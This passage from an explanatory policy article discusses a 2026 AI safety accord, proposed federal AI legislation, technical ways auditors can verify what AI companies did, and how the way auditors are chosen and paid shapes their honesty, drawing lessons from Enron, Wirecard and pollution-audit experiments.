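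House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that technical progress had already made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete, Duball reports. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but Congress could let a regulator set and update the standards. Trump argued that models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily. This defense of the accord fits poorly with its reliance on outside auditors, and METR's work suggests that outsiders can learn a good deal when a company gives them access.

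Critics doubt that companies will give auditors enough access unless the law requires it. Two weeks before the accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory independent audits and government safety standards (ARI, 2026). They also urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

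Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues more narrowly in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can find faults but "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves, which seems hard to dispute. Somebody also has to set standards for measurement, pass on the results of failed checks, and require companies to fix what the testers find. The accord leaves that last task to each company's board.

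Even a law would not be enough without good access to evidence. California has such a law, but its attorney general has complained about how little OpenAI hands over.

**The blocked Senate bill.** On the day Trump signed the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that, according to Warner's office, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. The defeat does not show whether a majority would have supported the bill. But the same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators from both parties could introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

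The House has its own proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026), which would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy advanced AI. Rubio-Licht reports that the bill would require the leading developers to host embedded outside evaluators and that OpenAI supports it. OpenAI now sets the terms of such assessments itself.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body to test advanced models before release, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing it. FINRA depends on legal backing to supervise American stockbrokers, although it is a private organization funded by their fees. Most brokers have to join by law, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees its rules. An AI body without such backing could not enforce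 its rules on a company that decided to leave.

Testing before release would also miss failures during internal use, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Brundage and colleagues instead want a body that supervises the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. The two ideas are compatible, since one body could set standards for testing models while another supervised the companies' auditors.

Elon Musk suggested that rival companies test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them. Few companies would want to show a competitor how their controls work.

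### Technical ways to check what a company did

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on a company's word can ask for records that are hard to falsify. Four kinds could help, though none covers everything an auditor would want to know.

| Method | A claim it could verify | Maturity | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | "The committee approved this model before we released it" | Common in other fields; across a whole AI company, possibly late 2027 | Events nobody recorded, and entries that were false from the start |
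| Computing records | "We carried out no large training run that we haven't disclosed" | Auditors can read samples now; full accounts possibly in early 2027 | Computers the auditor doesn't know about; the real purpose of a job |
| Hardware attestation | "Customers are using the version the auditor tested" | Small trials of related methods | Chips outside the scheme, physical tampering, and whether the tested version is safe |
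| Staff attestations | "Nobody overruled the safety team this quarter" | Available now | Lies, and facts the signatory doesn't know |

A tamper-evident log works by linking each entry to the one before it. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. The fingerprint of each new entry also depends on the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

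If someone later changes an old entry, that entry's fingerprint changes, and so does every later fingerprint. If the company sends its latest fingerprint to an auditor every evening, it can't rewrite last month's log without the auditor noticing. With such a log, OpenAI could have proved when its staff received the alert of June 27 and what they advised, unless they had discussed it only by phone.

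Computing records let an auditor compare the work a company reports with the work its chips could have done. A company with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days (100,000 × 24 × 90). If the recorded jobs add up to 200 million, the other 16 million may be idle time, repairs or an undisclosed training run.

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves when used efficiently. Those 16 million hours would allow about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a quarter of the amount that brings a model under California's SB 53. The auditor could therefore rule out a hidden training run on those chips large enough to fall under SB 53, but not a smaller one. A company could also rent chips elsewhere, so the auditor would want to see its payments to cloud providers.

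With hardware attestation, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. An auditor can check the signature with the manufacturer and compare the software with the approved version. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried a related method, in which evaluations run inside a protected area of Nvidia chips, but so far only on small systems that were not in production. The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer. Nvidia has signed the accord and sells chips to many of the companies that auditors would be checking, so the evidence depends partly on Nvidia's own conduct.

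At AAL-2, an auditor can use a simpler method to check whether customers get the tested version: build a statistical signature from the tested model's answers and see whether the public service matches it. This is less certain than a signed statement from the chip, but it needs no new hardware.

Staff attestations are the least technical of the four and could start immediately. Every quarter, the head of a safety team could sign a statement of how much computing power the team received, how many of its requests managers refused, and whether anyone overruled its advice. American law already requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A false statement about computing power would not usually carry that risk, though it might if the company repeated it to investors.

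The Nimrod safety case had signatures too, from people who had not read the reports. An attestation is more useful if it contains specific figures that the signatory must look up and the auditor can check against other records. Brundage and colleagues would add protected channels for employees and, at the highest level, rewards for anyone who reveals computing power the company has not accounted for.

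### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, so a company with something to hide can look for an auditor that is unlikely to find it. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

The auditor's incentive can be written as a simple comparison. Let F be the future income an auditor would lose by reporting an embarrassing fact, q the chance that someone later discovers the auditor left it out, and L what the auditor would lose in that case. An auditor who cares only about money will report the fact if

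F < q × L

If F is $5 million and L is $30 million (invented figures), the auditor will report it only if the chance of discovery, q, is above about 17%. Most remedies that governments have tried in financial auditing reduce F or increase q or L.

The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards. The fees do not prove that Andersen was lenient with Enron for money, and research on whether consulting fees make audits worse has had mixed results. But L was enormous, because Andersen stood to lose the whole firm, and this did not prevent the failure. The partners on the Enron account may have thought discovery unlikely, or may have cared more about their largest client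 than about the firm.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Independent directors, instead of managers, now have to hire and oversee a listed company's auditor. The act bars the auditor from selling the company many kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge has to change every five years. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors' work. The European Union later went further and required large listed companies to change their audit firm, generally every ten years.

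Companies still pay their auditors under all of these rules, and audits still fail. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing, after EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. In the United States, the oversight board reported that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board tends to inspect risky audits, so the typical audit is probably better, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong. The figure is known only because the board inspects auditors, and no equivalent body inspects AI auditors.

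The most direct evidence about auditor payment comes from pollution audits. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally the plants chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

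The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the source of the money. A pollution reading also has a right answer that a second technician can check, whereas two honest auditors could disagree about whether an AI company's staff feel free to raise problems. The repeated measurements would work best for claims that can be checked against records, such as whether a safety team got its processor-hours.

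A central fund for AI audits would be affordable. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, six would cost $30 million a year, which is little compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic alone expects to invest in embedded evaluation over five years. Finding enough auditors to assign at random would be harder, because few organizations are qualified. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments but still depends on the companies it assesses for access, so a fund would help only if companies could not refuse the auditor they were assigned.

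Two smaller changes would fit within the accord. The independent board committee could choose the auditor, as in financial auditing, instead of only reading the reports. And if a company withholds important evidence without a good reason, auditors could either refuse to give a clean opinion or draw a conclusion against the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this rule, which would discourage companies from narrowing an auditor's access partway through.

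They also think that at AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and they wanted progress on new ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026. The six companies are due to hire their auditors by then.
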